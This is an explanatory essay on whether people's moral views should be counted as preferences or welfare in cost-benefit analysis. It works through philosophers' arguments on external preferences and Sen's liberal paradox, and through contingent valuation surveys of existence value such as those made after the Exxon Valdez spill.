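Hanson is right that consistent judgments can be written as a ranking, but this does not show that anyone benefits when the ranking is satisfied. Suppose Tom judges a school essay contest. He ranks the twenty essays, and his ranking is complete and transitive, so an economist could represent it with a utility function. If the school gives the prize to his first choice, his ranking is satisfied, but he may be no better off. If he then learns that the winner copied the essay, he will say that he judged it wrongly, not that his tastes have changed.

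Hanson's post is about what people value, so he does not need to claim that Tom benefits. But then he and Cowen disagree less than they seem to. People's judgments about what is best may well include everything they believe about justice, but that does not make those beliefs correct. One reader of the post asked whether people could be wrong about the good even when they deliberate most carefully. If they can, a ranking of their moral choices describes what they believe is good, which may not be what is actually good.

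Manski's result has more force against Sagoff, because it shows that the students' two answers do not prove that the students have two kinds of attitude. But it doesn't settle what the −5 in the example stands for. It could measure how much worse the student's life goes if Disney builds the resort, or how bad she judges the resort to be. She would make the same choices either way, just as Rabin's two shoppers would buy the same grapes.

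The difference between preferences and moral judgments matters when economists add up losses across people. If a hundred people each lose a scenic view they love, there are a hundred losses to count. If a hundred students each judge that a resort would be wrong, they are all judging the same resort, and their number does not make it a hundred times worse. A planner might still want to give weight to their agreement, but it would be misleading to describe that weight as the students' welfare.

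Kopp's example of charity also shows less than he thinks. On his own account, he gives less in hard times because he has an ethical preference for looking after his children. People with two obligations and limited money must weigh them against each other, but doing so does not turn either obligation into a want. The example does show that moral views can have limits and relative weights, which Sagoff's contrast between prices and reasons tends to obscure.

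Kopp's claim that Dudgeon acted for his own benefit is harder to accept. Dudgeon says he had "no motive and no interest". Kopp could reply that Dudgeon would have felt terrible if the other man had died, and this may be true. But Peacock's account of commitment implies that this would not show that Dudgeon acted to avoid feeling terrible, or that a lifetime of guilt would have been worse for him than hanging. If Kopp instead means that whatever people choose must benefit them, he faces Overvold's objection about self-sacrifice.

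The charge of paternalism does not fit this dispute either, because the student at Gettysburg said she was not talking about her own good. An economist who insists that she would benefit if her view prevailed is the one disregarding what she said about herself.

Kaplow and Shavell avoid these problems if they count only the effects of moral views on people's lives, such as Ingrid's lost sleep after the town drains the marsh. It is less clear how they would treat her if she slept well. Their broad definition of well-being would include all of her concern for the marsh. But to distinguish a taste for fairness from an opinion, they use the example of the guilt someone might feel about supporting an unfair institution. Ingrid's $250 could reflect either a taste or an opinion.

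On the narrower reading, the council could also remove the harm to her by hiding the draining from her, which would be easy because she never walks by the marsh. She would be unlikely to agree that this answered her objection.

Kaplow and Shavell treat the claim that only well-being should guide policy as a moral position, not a taste, and they defend it at book length. If they lived in Ingrid's town, they would presumably want the council to consider their arguments, not just record that two residents like welfarism. This does not make their theory inconsistent, since they can say that arguments about what policy should aim at do not belong in a social welfare function. Sagoff could accept that. He agrees with them that a bare opinion about policy is no part of anyone's well-being, but disagrees that well-being is the only thing that should guide the council.

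### Consumption as a public value

Even if moral views are judgments, Sagoff may be wrong about which concerns people have as consumers and which they have as citizens. He says the students want the ski resort as consumers and want to protect the valley as citizens. Keat replies that consumption is also a public value. Many people believe that a good society gives everyone, not just themselves, the chance to enjoy what money can buy.

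Keat suggests changing Sagoff's classroom experiment slightly by asking the students to consider the interests of everyone who might enjoy the resort, not only whether they would go there themselves. They might still have rejected the resort, but they would have had to weigh other families' pleasure against the wilderness, and they would have done this as citizens. Keat sees nothing more selfish in deciding for the resort than in deciding against it. He also thinks the conflict exists within private life, since one person can want both a wild valley and a ski slope for their own enjoyment.

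This changes the basis for any objection to pricing moral views. Keat shares Sagoff's dislike of cost-benefit analysis for environmental decisions, but he points out that citizens could choose to use it after debating whether they should. They would then be giving consumption priority over nature, and in his view opponents would have to argue that this priority was wrong, not just that the citizens had confused two roles.

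In the town, Rosa could also speak for more than herself. She could tell the council that it ought to provide work for people who have none, and that it is good for a town to have a resort where ordinary families can afford a holiday. These are judgments about the community just as much as Ingrid's is, and the council would have to consider Rosa's reasons too.

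## Should moral views be left out even if they are preferences?

If Kopp and Hanson are right that a moral view is a preference like any other, the council could give Ingrid's view a number and add it to the rest, but it might still have good reasons not to.

Imagine that one resident would gain 10 from reading a novel that some of the neighbours think immoral. Each neighbour who disapproves loses 1 if the resident reads it. With n disapproving neighbours, allowing the book changes the total by

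10 − n

Ten such neighbours balance the reader's gain, and with eleven a ban gives the higher total, even though nobody was going to make them read the book. If the reader loved the book more, it would take more neighbours to outweigh the gain.

Hedonists face this problem too, since they would count any distress the neighbours feel at the thought of someone reading the book.

### The intolerant majority

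Chang starts from a more serious example, which the philosopher Bernard Williams used against utilitarianism. Most people in a society despise a small minority and find "even the knowledge of its presence" very disagreeable. If the majority is large enough and its prejudice strong enough, the utilitarian sum may favour removing the minority. Williams asked whether the majority's unpleasant experiences should count at all.

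Amartya Sen made a similar complaint about every form of welfarism. Suppose one person has a utility of 4 and another, who is richer, has 10. The government could tax the richer person to help the poorer one, or it could let the poorer person, a sadist, torture the richer one. Suppose the utilities come out at 8 and 7 either way. A welfarist must then rank the tax and the torture equally, and a utilitarian must prefer both to doing nothing, because the total rises from 14 to 15.

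The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare accepted this kind of reasoning. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), he wrote that if a Nazi's desire not to have Jews around were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering that satisfying it would cause, the Nazi ought to get what he wants. Hare's method also treats moral ideals as desires. It requires people making a moral decision to set their own ideals aside while they judge, then count them as the desires of one affected person among many.

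But Hare thought that no real Nazi had such intense desires, and that it is unfair to test a moral theory on fantastic cases. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life, people rely on fairly simple principles from their upbringing, which they can apply quickly and under stress. Someone with plenty of time and complete knowledge could instead work out what is best in a particular case, and which simple principles to teach. Our horror at giving the Nazi what he wants comes from the everyday principles. Those principles suit the cases people are likely to meet, so Hare thought critics could not refute utilitarianism by applying them to a case that nobody will meet. He added that a sadist's victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, that sadists can often find other pleasures or be cured, and that indulging them has enormous side effects.

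Chang replies that the example does not need a fanatic, because many weak preferences can outweigh a strong one. In the case of the novel, each neighbour loses only a tenth of what the reader gains, but eleven neighbours together lose more than the reader gains. Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, conceded that with a large enough ratio of Nazis to Jews, a sum that included every preference would favour killing all the Jews. Discounting the hostile preferences would not solve the problem. If the council counted each neighbour's disapproval at a tenth of its strength, a ban would still win with 101 disapproving neighbours instead of 11.

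Chang also points out that Hare shows only that our reactions to strange cases could be mistaken. Someone might think about the Nazi at leisure, with all the facts, and still conclude that hatred should not count. And not all the cases are strange. A government might be deciding whether to restrict immigration when the other arguments are so evenly balanced that counting voters' dislike of foreigners would settle the matter. The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), where it held that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had remarried a man of another race. The Court accepted that private prejudices may be beyond the law's reach, but said that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

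Hare, like Kaplow and Shavell, suggests that tolerant policies may make people less prejudiced in the long run. That may be true, but as Chang says, persecuting a minority would be wrong even if the persecutors could never change.

### Double counting

If a majority can outvote a minority because of ordinary feelings, the council needs a rule about which preferences to leave out. It also needs a reason for the rule, or officials could drop any preference they disliked.

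In 1977 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed counting personal preferences and ignoring external ones. In one of his examples, a law school excludes black applicants. A white applicant might favour this policy because it improves his chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that utilitarianism appeals to us because it treats everyone's wishes equally, and that counting external preferences corrupts this equality through "a form of double counting".

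Suppose Rosa and Tom equally want the last place on a council training course. Five neighbours have no use for the place but would like Tom to have it, because they are fond of his family. If the council counts only personal preferences, Rosa and Tom are tied at 1 each. If it also counts the neighbours' preferences, Tom wins by 6 to 1. Dworkin would object that Rosa has lost because people like her less, although nobody needed the place more than she did.

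Six people want Tom to have the place and each of them counts once, so strictly speaking nobody's preference has been counted twice. Chang thinks the phrase "double counting" begs the question, because it fits only if we have already decided that the neighbours' preferences should not count. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that leaving these preferences out was a form of undercounting, which denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it. The remaining argument is that a person's share of scarce goods should not depend on how much other people like or respect them. This principle of fairness is plausible, but it does not follow from the idea of counting everyone equally.

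### Preferences that compete with the theory

Dworkin's other argument is about political preferences. Utilitarian officials believe they should give everyone's preferences equal weight. A Nazi wants them to give less weight to the preferences of Jews. Dworkin thinks the officials can't treat this like a preference for a flavour of ice cream, because the Nazi is proposing a different way to weigh preferences. If they believe their own theory, they must believe his is false, and they should try to defeat his preference rather than help to fulfil it.

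This argument excludes many moral views. John Rawls's theory of justice, which Chang finds far more appealing than Nazism, is also a rival to utilitarianism, so officials would have to ignore people who want a society run on Rawls's principles. They would also have to ignore Ingrid if she thinks the marsh matters apart from anyone's preferences. Yet the argument does not exclude prejudice that isn't based on a theory. A man who simply enjoys seeing people like himself do well is not making a claim about justice, so his preference would still count, and enough people like him could tip many decisions against everyone else.

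Dworkin says that a utilitarian who counts preferences based on rival political theories contradicts utilitarianism. Chang thinks this goes too far, because an official can believe that a theory is false, argue against it in public, and still count the preferences of people who believe it. Kaplow and Shavell do much the same when they criticise notions of fairness but count people's tastes for fairness. Chang instead objects that such an official becomes, in part, a "political pollster", who may have to sacrifice some people's personal interests to a theory the official considers false, just because it is popular.

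For example, suppose an official rejects corrective justice but finds that a new court is worth building only because many residents believe in corrective justice. She then publishes a book that changes most of their minds, and the court is no longer worth building, although nothing has changed for the accident victims. The case for a new theatre also depends on how many people like plays, but people who stop liking plays do not usually think they were mistaken to enjoy them. The residents wanted the court because they thought justice required it, and most of them would not have wanted the town to build it if they were wrong about that.

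### Harsanyi's two exclusions

Harsanyi distinguishes people's personal preferences from their moral preferences, and uses only the personal ones to define social utility. Personal preferences need not be selfish, but they give more weight to the person's own interests, family and friends than to strangers. Moral preferences are the ones people have when they try to judge impartially what would be best for society. Including them in social utility would be like asking several accountants to total a column of figures and then adding their totals to the column.

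This is a good reason to leave out a moral view that is an estimate of the total. If Ingrid believes that the resort would make the townspeople worse off overall, the council should check her reasoning, but her belief is not a further loss. The comparison works less well if she accepts that the resort would make people better off but still thinks draining the marsh would be wrong, because she is then disputing what should be counted in the total.

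Harsanyi also excludes personal preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when they are fully informed. He thinks that our moral obligations to others rest on goodwill and human sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. He writes that a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality".

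Later he accepted Dworkin's broader rule and excluded all external preferences, including kind ones. The appeal to goodwill does not support this rule, since goodwill towards Ingrid might well be a reason to help her save the marsh. Chang offers a reason to exclude some of the kind ones too. Utilitarians aim to give equal weight to everyone's equal interests, and a preference that favours some people over others conflicts with that aim even if it involves no hostility or political theory. An impartial observer would therefore ignore both the neighbours' fondness for Tom's family and racial loyalty.

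### Filters and rights

Philosophers call this practice laundering preferences, a phrase associated with the political philosopher Robert Goodin. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that amounts of utility alone cannot distinguish a starving man's gain from better food from his gain when someone indulges his sadism. He proposes "input filters", which exclude certain classes of preference before the rest are added up. According to Chang, Goodin justifies the filters by arguing that the choice to decide things by adding up preferences limits the kinds of preference one can count. A society would hardly have a reason to consult everyone if it then gave full weight to the wish that some people not be consulted.

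This reasoning probably needs a moral standard of its own. *Individual preferences and social justice* argues that officials who compare people's claims must use a standard that does not come from the preferences themselves. The essay adapts an example from Arrow, in which one person is content with water and soy flour while another is miserable without fine food and wine. To make them equally satisfied, a town would have to spend far more on the second person. Most people would think that unfair, even though both preferences are personal and neither is malicious.

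The council could also keep the total as it is and give the reader a right to read the novel. *Individual preferences and social justice* describes this as the classical liberal strategy, in which a constitution protects certain interests whatever the majority wants. With eleven disapproving neighbours, filtering out their disapproval raises the total from −1 to 10, while a right leaves it at −1 but forbids the council to act on it. Dworkin thinks a democracy needs such rights because a ballot does not show how much of a vote comes from an external preference.

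However, rights protect only certain interests. No one has a right to have the council repair their street first. If most residents dislike the people in one street and would enjoy seeing them wait, only a filter would keep that dislike out of the decision.

### Moral views about one's own life

Dworkin also wanted to exclude personal preferences that depend on external ones, such as a person's wish to have less of some good on condition that others will then have more of it. Chang thinks this goes too far. Suppose recycling takes Ingrid an hour she could spend on something worth 10 to her, and doing what she thinks is right is worth 12 to her. Leaving aside any benefit to others, she gains 2 by recycling. But if the council ignores the 12 because it comes from her moral convictions, it records a loss of 10. It then has a reason to discourage her from recycling, and even to stop her by force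 if that would be cheap enough.

Kaplow and Shavell make the same objection with the example of an opera singer who performs because she likes to please an audience and would not do it for the fee alone. They say that under Dworkin's rule she should not be allowed to perform. Chang presumes that Dworkin did not intend such policies and amends the rule to avoid them. Under the amended rule, the council should count moral views when they affect what people want for their own lives, and ignore them only when they concern how other people live. If some residents have moral reasons for not wanting to see pornography in the street, the council can count this when it decides what shops may put in their windows. It should not count their wish that nobody watch pornography at home.

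BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external one is about what other people do or get. This distinction is hard to apply to the marsh, because Ingrid's preference is external if she says she wants the developer to leave the marsh alone, but personal if she says she wants to live in a town that keeps its marshes. The result of Overvold's test for well-being depends on her wording in the same way.

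Chang notices that Dworkin never defines a "good". If satisfying an external preference is a good for the person who has it, then every external preference is also a personal one. Dworkin must therefore have meant something narrower, and Chang suggests that he may have meant only a person's own sensory or physical experiences. On that reading, the council would count Tom's pleasure in the view but not Ingrid's conviction.

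### Sen's liberal paradox

People who leave out external preferences may recommend something that nobody wants. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, begins with the common objection that majority decisions can be illiberal. He shows that even the weak Pareto principle, which applies only when everyone agrees, can conflict with individual liberty.

His example concerns two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy it even more if Prude had to. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out their rankings:

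| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Second choice | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Last choice | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a right to decide whether to read the book. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd's preference should decide, because only his own reading is at stake. So Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. For the same reason, Prude's preference should decide between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, so nobody reading it is better. But both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the weak Pareto principle, Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it. Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than one of the others, and there is no best choice.

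An example with invented numbers illustrates what happens if the council filters out external preferences. Suppose Lewd gains 3 from reading the book and Prude loses 3 from reading it. Lewd also gains 5 if Prude reads it, and Prude loses 5 if Lewd does.

| Outcome | Prude's utility | Lewd's utility | Total | Total without external preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
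| Prude reads it | −3 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Lewd reads it | −5 | 3 | −2 | 3 |

The filtered total is highest when Lewd reads the book, yet both men would rather Prude read it. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem implies that any continuous standard that depends on more than utilities will sometimes conflict with unanimous preferences in this way.

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. In the introduction to their book, Sen and Williams explain why a stronger desire need not matter more. A man may care more about stopping a woman from reading a book than about avoiding it himself, yet he may have a right over his own reading but has none over hers. Robert Nozick went further and treated rights as limits on what society may choose between, so once Lewd has decided to read and Prude has decided not to, nothing is left for a social ranking to settle. List (2004), in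 *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, finds that a version of the paradox also applies to Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom.

### Rights that people can trade

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights by agreement. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to. In the table, this would raise Prude's utility from −5 to −3 and Lewd's from 3 to 5. Chang defends this solution because a liberal who stopped two adults from making such a bargain would overrule their choices about what matters more to them.

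Sen objected that personal rights always give way to the Pareto principle under Gibbard's scheme. Chang answers that a person's external preference outweighs only that person's own personal preference, and only because the person ranks them that way. Sen also doubted that Lewd could make sure Prude read the book. This practical difficulty does not show that the bargain would be undesirable if they could enforce it.

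Sen's other reply was that Lewd might refuse the bargain because he believes in letting people read what they like. Chang says that Lewd then does not prefer the bargain, all things considered, so the Pareto principle no longer favours it. Sen resists this by defining utility as happiness or desire, so both men could be happier with a bargain that one of them would refuse on principle. But it is hard to see why the council should insist on an improvement that one of the supposed beneficiaries does not want.

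Chang builds a theory of social welfare on this idea. Under it, officials count external preferences when everybody prefers the same change, and ignore them when satisfying them would leave somebody worse off. Suppose Prude and Lewd must also divide some money, which would benefit them equally, and Lewd would enjoy seeing Prude poor. Ordinary utilitarianism would give Lewd the larger share. In Chang's theory, Prude reads the book because both men prefer that, but they divide the money equally because Prude has not agreed to give up his half.

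Whether Prude gives up his right can depend on what Lewd is able to do. If Lewd doesn't know the book's language, Prude has no reason to bargain, since nobody will read it. If Lewd can read it, Prude may agree to read it himself. Chang accepts this dependence, although Kaplow and Shavell's independence condition rules it out.

However, unanimity is rare in a real town. If 999 residents want the council to spend $5 per person on saving a distant forest, and one would rather keep the $5, the plan lacks unanimous support. The external preferences of the 999 are then left out, so the filtered sum includes only the cost of saving the forest. The 999 could still donate their own money, but each might prefer to leave that to the others.

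### Who loses when the council filters preferences

Excluding external preferences excludes compassion as well as bigotry. Suppose the council of a town of 100 people must decide whether to allow a farm to keep hens in small cages. The cages would make eggs cheaper, which would be worth 1 to each resident, a gain of 100. Sixty residents think the cages are cruel and would each lose 3 if the council allowed them, a loss of 180. If the council counts both, allowing the cages produces a net loss of 80. If it leaves out the residents' concern for the hens, allowing them produces a gain of 100.

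The council can avoid this result by counting the hens' well-being. If there are 200 hens and each would lose 2, the cages cause a loss of 400, which outweighs the benefit of cheaper eggs. This seems a better reason to forbid the cages than the residents' feelings, because it does not depend on how many residents care. If only ten residents minded, the sum of all human preferences would favor the cages by 100 to 30, although the hens would suffer just as much.

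But somebody has to estimate what the hens lose and compare it with the price of eggs. Neither hens nor people who will be born in a hundred years can answer a survey. Foreigners can, but a council or national government may count only its own residents. If a government excludes its citizens' hostility to refugees, it must also exclude other citizens' wish to help them. Unless it counts the refugees' well-being, its decision will then depend entirely on what citizens stand to gain or lose.

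The filter does less harm to people already included in the sum. A resident who cares equally about everyone in the town will favour whichever option has the highest total of personal preferences, so leaving out her concern does not change the ranking unless she also cares about someone the council has not counted.

A narrower filter might exclude bigotry and keep compassion. The legal scholar Edwin Baker, whom Chang cites, suggests excluding only external preferences that deny people's equal worth. Ingrid's view of the marsh would still count, and so would concern for hens. But another legal scholar, Larry Alexander, points out that someone can believe that only heterosexual relationships are moral without believing that gay people are worth less. Baker's filter would not exclude that preference, and if enough people held it, their preferences could still outweigh a gay couple's. To prevent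 this, officials would have to judge more of the content of people's moral views, which they may do badly.

Counting everyone's well-being directly would protect the hens, the refugees and future people, but it might not satisfy Ingrid. The council could count whatever the herons and frogs would suffer if the developer drained the marsh. But if she thinks the marsh would be worth keeping even if nothing in it could feel anything, the council has no further well-being to count in support of her view. If it then ignores her preference and counts only well-being, it acts as if her view were false. Her view may be false, but the council has to answer her reasons, and it can't do that by adopting a rule against counting external preferences.

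## What happens when officials price moral views?

The council could ask what Ingrid's view is worth to her in money instead of leaving it out. US agencies have been doing this since the 1980s, first for wilderness and wildlife and later for the treatment of prisoners and disabled people.

### Asking people what they would pay

Economists can estimate what Tom's view is worth by comparing the prices of houses with and without one. Ingrid never goes near the marsh, so nothing she buys shows what it is worth to her. If she would still pay to keep it, economists say that it has existence value for her. They measure this value with surveys, a method called contingent valuation. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) said they knew of no other way to measure it.

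An interviewer describes some damage and a programme that would prevent it, then asks what the household would pay for the programme. Some surveys ask for the highest amount it would pay. Arrow and colleagues distrust this question because people rarely have to put a price on a public good, and they can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it. They recommend an imaginary referendum in which each person votes yes or no to a stated tax.

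A single vote on a proposed tax shows only whether a household would pay that much, so researchers ask randomly chosen groups about different amounts. Suppose 80% of one group would pay $10 to save the marsh, 50% of another would pay $50, and 20% of a third would pay $150. The median household would then pay at most $50. The average is harder to estimate because it depends on how much more the households willing to pay $150 would pay.

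The researchers then multiply the average answer by the number of households, so the total depends heavily on which households they include. At $50 per household, the marsh is worth $50,000 to a town of 1,000 households. If the survey covered the whole United States and the average was only $5, the total would be about $500 million.

Arrow and colleagues say the correct measure of damage that has already happened is the smallest payment people would accept as compensation. Survey designers seldom ask for this amount because the answers tend to be unrealistically high. Instead, they ask what people would pay to prevent a similar accident in future, which gives a lower figure. The gap could be enormous for someone like Ingrid, who can pay no more than she has but might refuse any sum as compensation.

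### Existence value in court

In 1986 the US Interior Department issued rules for calculating what polluters owe for damage to public natural resources. Officials had to use market prices wherever a reasonably competitive market existed. By that standard a fur seal was worth $15, the price of its pelt. Officials could count existence value only if they could not establish any value from people's use of the resource. States and environmental groups challenged these limits in court, while companies challenged the use of surveys.

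A federal appeals court decided the case, *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, in July 1989. It held that market prices do not fully capture the value of animals such as bald eagles and blue whales. It said that existence values "reflect utility derived by humans from a resource", so damage assessments should normally include them. The court also allowed the surveys and thought better questions could prevent exaggerated answers. Olson (1989) wrote in *Natural Resource Damages in the Wake of the Ohio and Colorado Decisions* that this ruling and a companion decision substantially increased companies' liability.

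The court described existence value as utility that people derive, and so treated a concern like Ingrid's as a benefit to her. Sagoff calls this a category mistake. The court gave the point only one sentence, probably because the law required it to measure losses but not to identify the attitudes behind them.

The ruling came four months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. Most Americans would never see that coast, but the damage upset many of them. A survey for the state of Alaska put the lost existence value at about $2.8 billion. Exxon sponsored a collection of research attacking the method. After Congress passed a new law on oil spills in 1990, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write its own rules on damages. It asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys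 could be trusted.

### Lakes, rescue equipment and birds

If these answers measure how much people value something, they should usually be higher when people are offered more of it. In the mid-1980s Kahneman reported that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all the lakes of Ontario than in those of one small region, Muskoka. He and the economist Jack Knetsch later asked one group what they would pay for better disaster preparedness, and another what they would pay for just one part of it, better rescue equipment and personnel. The two groups offered about the same amount. *Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992) called such payments a purchase of moral satisfaction.

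The best-known experiment was part of the research that Exxon sponsored. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three separate groups what they would pay to stop 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88, respectively. That is about 4 cents per bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

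People might reasonably care less about each additional bird, but Arrow and colleagues found it hard to see how anyone could care a good deal about the first 2,000 and hardly at all about the next 198,000. They also noted that the survey may have made both losses seem negligible, because it described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%".

Carson (1997) defends the surveys in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. Carson, who had worked on the Alaska study, points out that Kahneman never published a statistical test of the claim about the lakes, though textbooks repeated it as fact. Kahneman's own graph implies that people would pay about 50% more for all of Ontario than for Muskoka. The data came from a short telephone survey that gave respondents very little information about the lakes or how anyone would protect them.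 Carson also counts more than 30 tests in which researchers offered different amounts of a good to separate groups, and argues that careful surveys can generally avoid the problem.

But a survey can pass this kind of test easily. Economic theory predicts that people will pay more for more of what they want, though Carson says it does not predict how much more. If the third group had offered $110 for a hundred times as many birds, the survey would have passed with a large enough sample. An agency deciding whether to spend ten times as much to save ten times as many birds would still have learned very little.

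Carson readily accepts a different effect, in which the amount people offer for a good depends on when they are asked about it. Someone who has just agreed to pay $50 for one marsh has less money left and may see less need for a second, so might offer only $10 for it. If the interviewer asks about the second marsh first, that marsh gets the $50 offer. Ordinary economic theory predicts this effect, so it doesn't show that people are confused. But it means a marsh has no single existence value that an agency could use in every decision.

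### Payment or approval?

Many people in these surveys offer nothing, and many of the others offer a substantial sum. The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman noticed the same pattern in charitable donations, where most people give nothing to most charities but at least $10 or $20 to the ones they support. They concluded that the survey answers express approval of a programme, along with the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. On this reading, someone who offers $80 for the birds is saying that people should protect birds from oil, and would say the same about 2,000 birds or 200,000.

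Psychologists found some support for this in *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, where they asked people about 16 threats to health or the environment. The average amounts people offered to pay closely tracked other measures of their attitudes, including a simple rating of how important each threat was. People also offered somewhat more when humans had caused the harm than when nature had. That is odd if they were only buying a certain amount of protection, but it makes sense if they were also expressing disapproval.

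The form of payment seems to matter too. Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994), in *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, found that a psychological model of altruism explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. So surveys about donations and surveys about taxes may measure different attitudes, even if both report the result in dollars.

The approval reading fits Sagoff's account of moral views, but it doesn't make the survey figures a good measure of those views. Someone who thinks killing birds is wrong will usually think killing 200,000 is worse than killing 2,000. If people's answers barely change with the number of birds killed, they are a poor measure of both how bad people think the harm is and how much it affects them.

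Arrow and colleagues also reviewed experiments that compared promises with real payments. In Montana, researchers asked one group whether they would give money to maintain the flow of two rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked another group to give on the spot. More people said yes when the payment was hypothetical, although those who said yes offered similar amounts in both groups. In Norway, people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they actually paid when given the chance. But surveys also exaggerate demand for ordinary goods. In one study, surveys sometimes overestimated the number of people who would buy strawberries by as much as 50%.

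The panel concluded that good surveys could be "the starting point" for a court deciding on damages. It asked for long interviews, preferably in person, a referendum question, and clear reminders that respondents could spend the money on other things. It said that researchers choosing between methods should use the one likely to give the lower figure. The panel would reject a survey whose answers varied too little with the size of the damage.

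The panel also noticed a problem with the warm glow that better questions would not remove. Suppose Ingrid would pay $250 to save the marsh, $100 of it for the satisfaction of having done her part. If someone drains the marsh without asking her, she loses the marsh but never had that satisfaction, so a court that awarded her $250 would be compensating her partly for a good deed she did not get to do. The panel suggested that this part of her willingness to pay might be real and still "not properly compensable".

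Carson thinks motives matter little to economists, provided that people would actually pay. He quotes the economist Glenn Harrison, who said that he calls his own utility "jolly" and that what other people call theirs is their business. This is a good defence if the aim is to predict payments, but a court that wants to compensate people for a loss also needs to know what they have lost.

### Counting other people's benefits

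Motives matter for another reason when people pay partly for each other's sake. Suppose a planned park would affect only Rosa and Tom. It would be worth 60 to each of them and cost each 70 in tax. The total benefit is 120 and the total cost is 140, so the park fails a cost-benefit test.

Now suppose each also cares about the other, and counts half of the other's benefit. The park is then worth 60 + 30 = 90 to each, and it passes by 180 to 140. But if Rosa cares how well Tom's life is going, she should care about his tax bill as well. The result depends on what each of them includes:

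| What Rosa and Tom each count | Total benefit | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own benefit and cost | 120 | 140 | Fails |
| Also half the other's benefit | 180 | 140 | Passes |
| Also half the other's benefit and half the other's cost | 180 | 210 | Fails |

In the last row, each resident loses 10 directly and counts half of the other's loss of 10, so each is worse off by 15. Neither wants the park, and caring about each other makes them want it less. An analyst who used the middle row would approve a project that both residents oppose.

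The economist Paul Milgrom used this kind of reasoning in the Exxon-sponsored volume to argue that analysts should leave sympathy out of their calculations. Another economist, Theodore Bergstrom, has made a more general argument. Suppose people care about others only by wanting them to be well off by their own standards. If a project costs more than it is worth to people for their own sakes, the town could drop it and divide the savings so that everyone is better off in their own affairs. Everyone who wishes the others well would prefer this too. The project therefore cannot be the best use of the money, however much people care about each other.

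This holds even if one person cares a great deal about another. Suppose a park that only Rosa would use would cost Tom, who alone would pay for it, 70 and benefit her by 60. If he is generous enough to consider this, he could give her 65 in cash instead, and both would be better off. The argument assumes that Tom can give Rosa money directly. If he can't, he might sensibly support the park.

The result changes if people care about others having one particular good. Suppose Rosa wants Tom to have a park because she thinks fresh air would do him good, and she doesn't mind what it costs him. If Tom feels the same about her, each gets 60 + 30 − 70 = 20 from the project, and both want it. The middle row now describes their preferences correctly. It is less clear whether the park makes them better off, since each still pays 70 for something worth 60 in their own lives.

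A survey could distinguish the two cases by telling people both what others would get and what they would pay. If Rosa cares about Tom's well-being as a whole, she would pay up to 90 for the park if he could use it free. Once she learns that he must pay 70, her limit falls to 55, because she also counts half of his net loss of 10. Two limits of 55 total 110, less than the park's cost of 140, so the survey gives the right answer. If she cares only about his having a park, her limit stays at 90. Carson could fairly say that such a survey needs no question about motives. But most surveys describe what a programme would do for other people in more detail than what those people would pay.

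None of this is a reason to ignore Ingrid's payment for the marsh. The marsh pays no taxes, and she is not paying for Rosa's or Tom's sake, so the analysis has not left out a matching cost that she would also care about. Concern for wild animals is similar. The objection to counting such concern has to be that it is a judgment, or that it reflects no loss to the person who has it.

### Moral commitments as welfare losses

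In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that agencies should count people's moral views because people lose something when others violate those views. They compare two people. Jane cannot tolerate seafood, and a new law on food labels saves her $1,000 a year because she no longer needs to shop at specialist stores. Sam gives $1,000 a year to a charity that protects dolphins from tuna nets. Everyone agrees that Jane's saving is a benefit. Posner and Sunstein say that a law protecting dolphins can benefit Sam too, because he suffers when he hears that dolphins have died in nets.

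Posner and Sunstein want officials to count the distress of people like Sam, but they don't claim it is the main reason to protect dolphins. As with the caged hens, what happens to the animals matters regardless of how many people care about it, so Posner and Sunstein also want officials to consider the harm to the dolphins separately.

Congress often tells an agency to pursue a moral aim without saying how much the agency may make companies spend on it. Posner and Sunstein think pricing moral views would help with this. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to disclose whether they used minerals that finance armed groups in and around Congo. It expected the rule to cost $3–4 billion at first and $207–609 million a year afterwards, but said it could not quantify the benefits. A court accepted this and added that setting lives saved against dollars would be an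 "apples-to-bricks comparison". Posner and Sunstein reply that the Commission could at least have asked what Americans would pay for the information. Without any figure, it could not explain why a rule costing $5 billion was reasonable and one costing $50 billion would not be.

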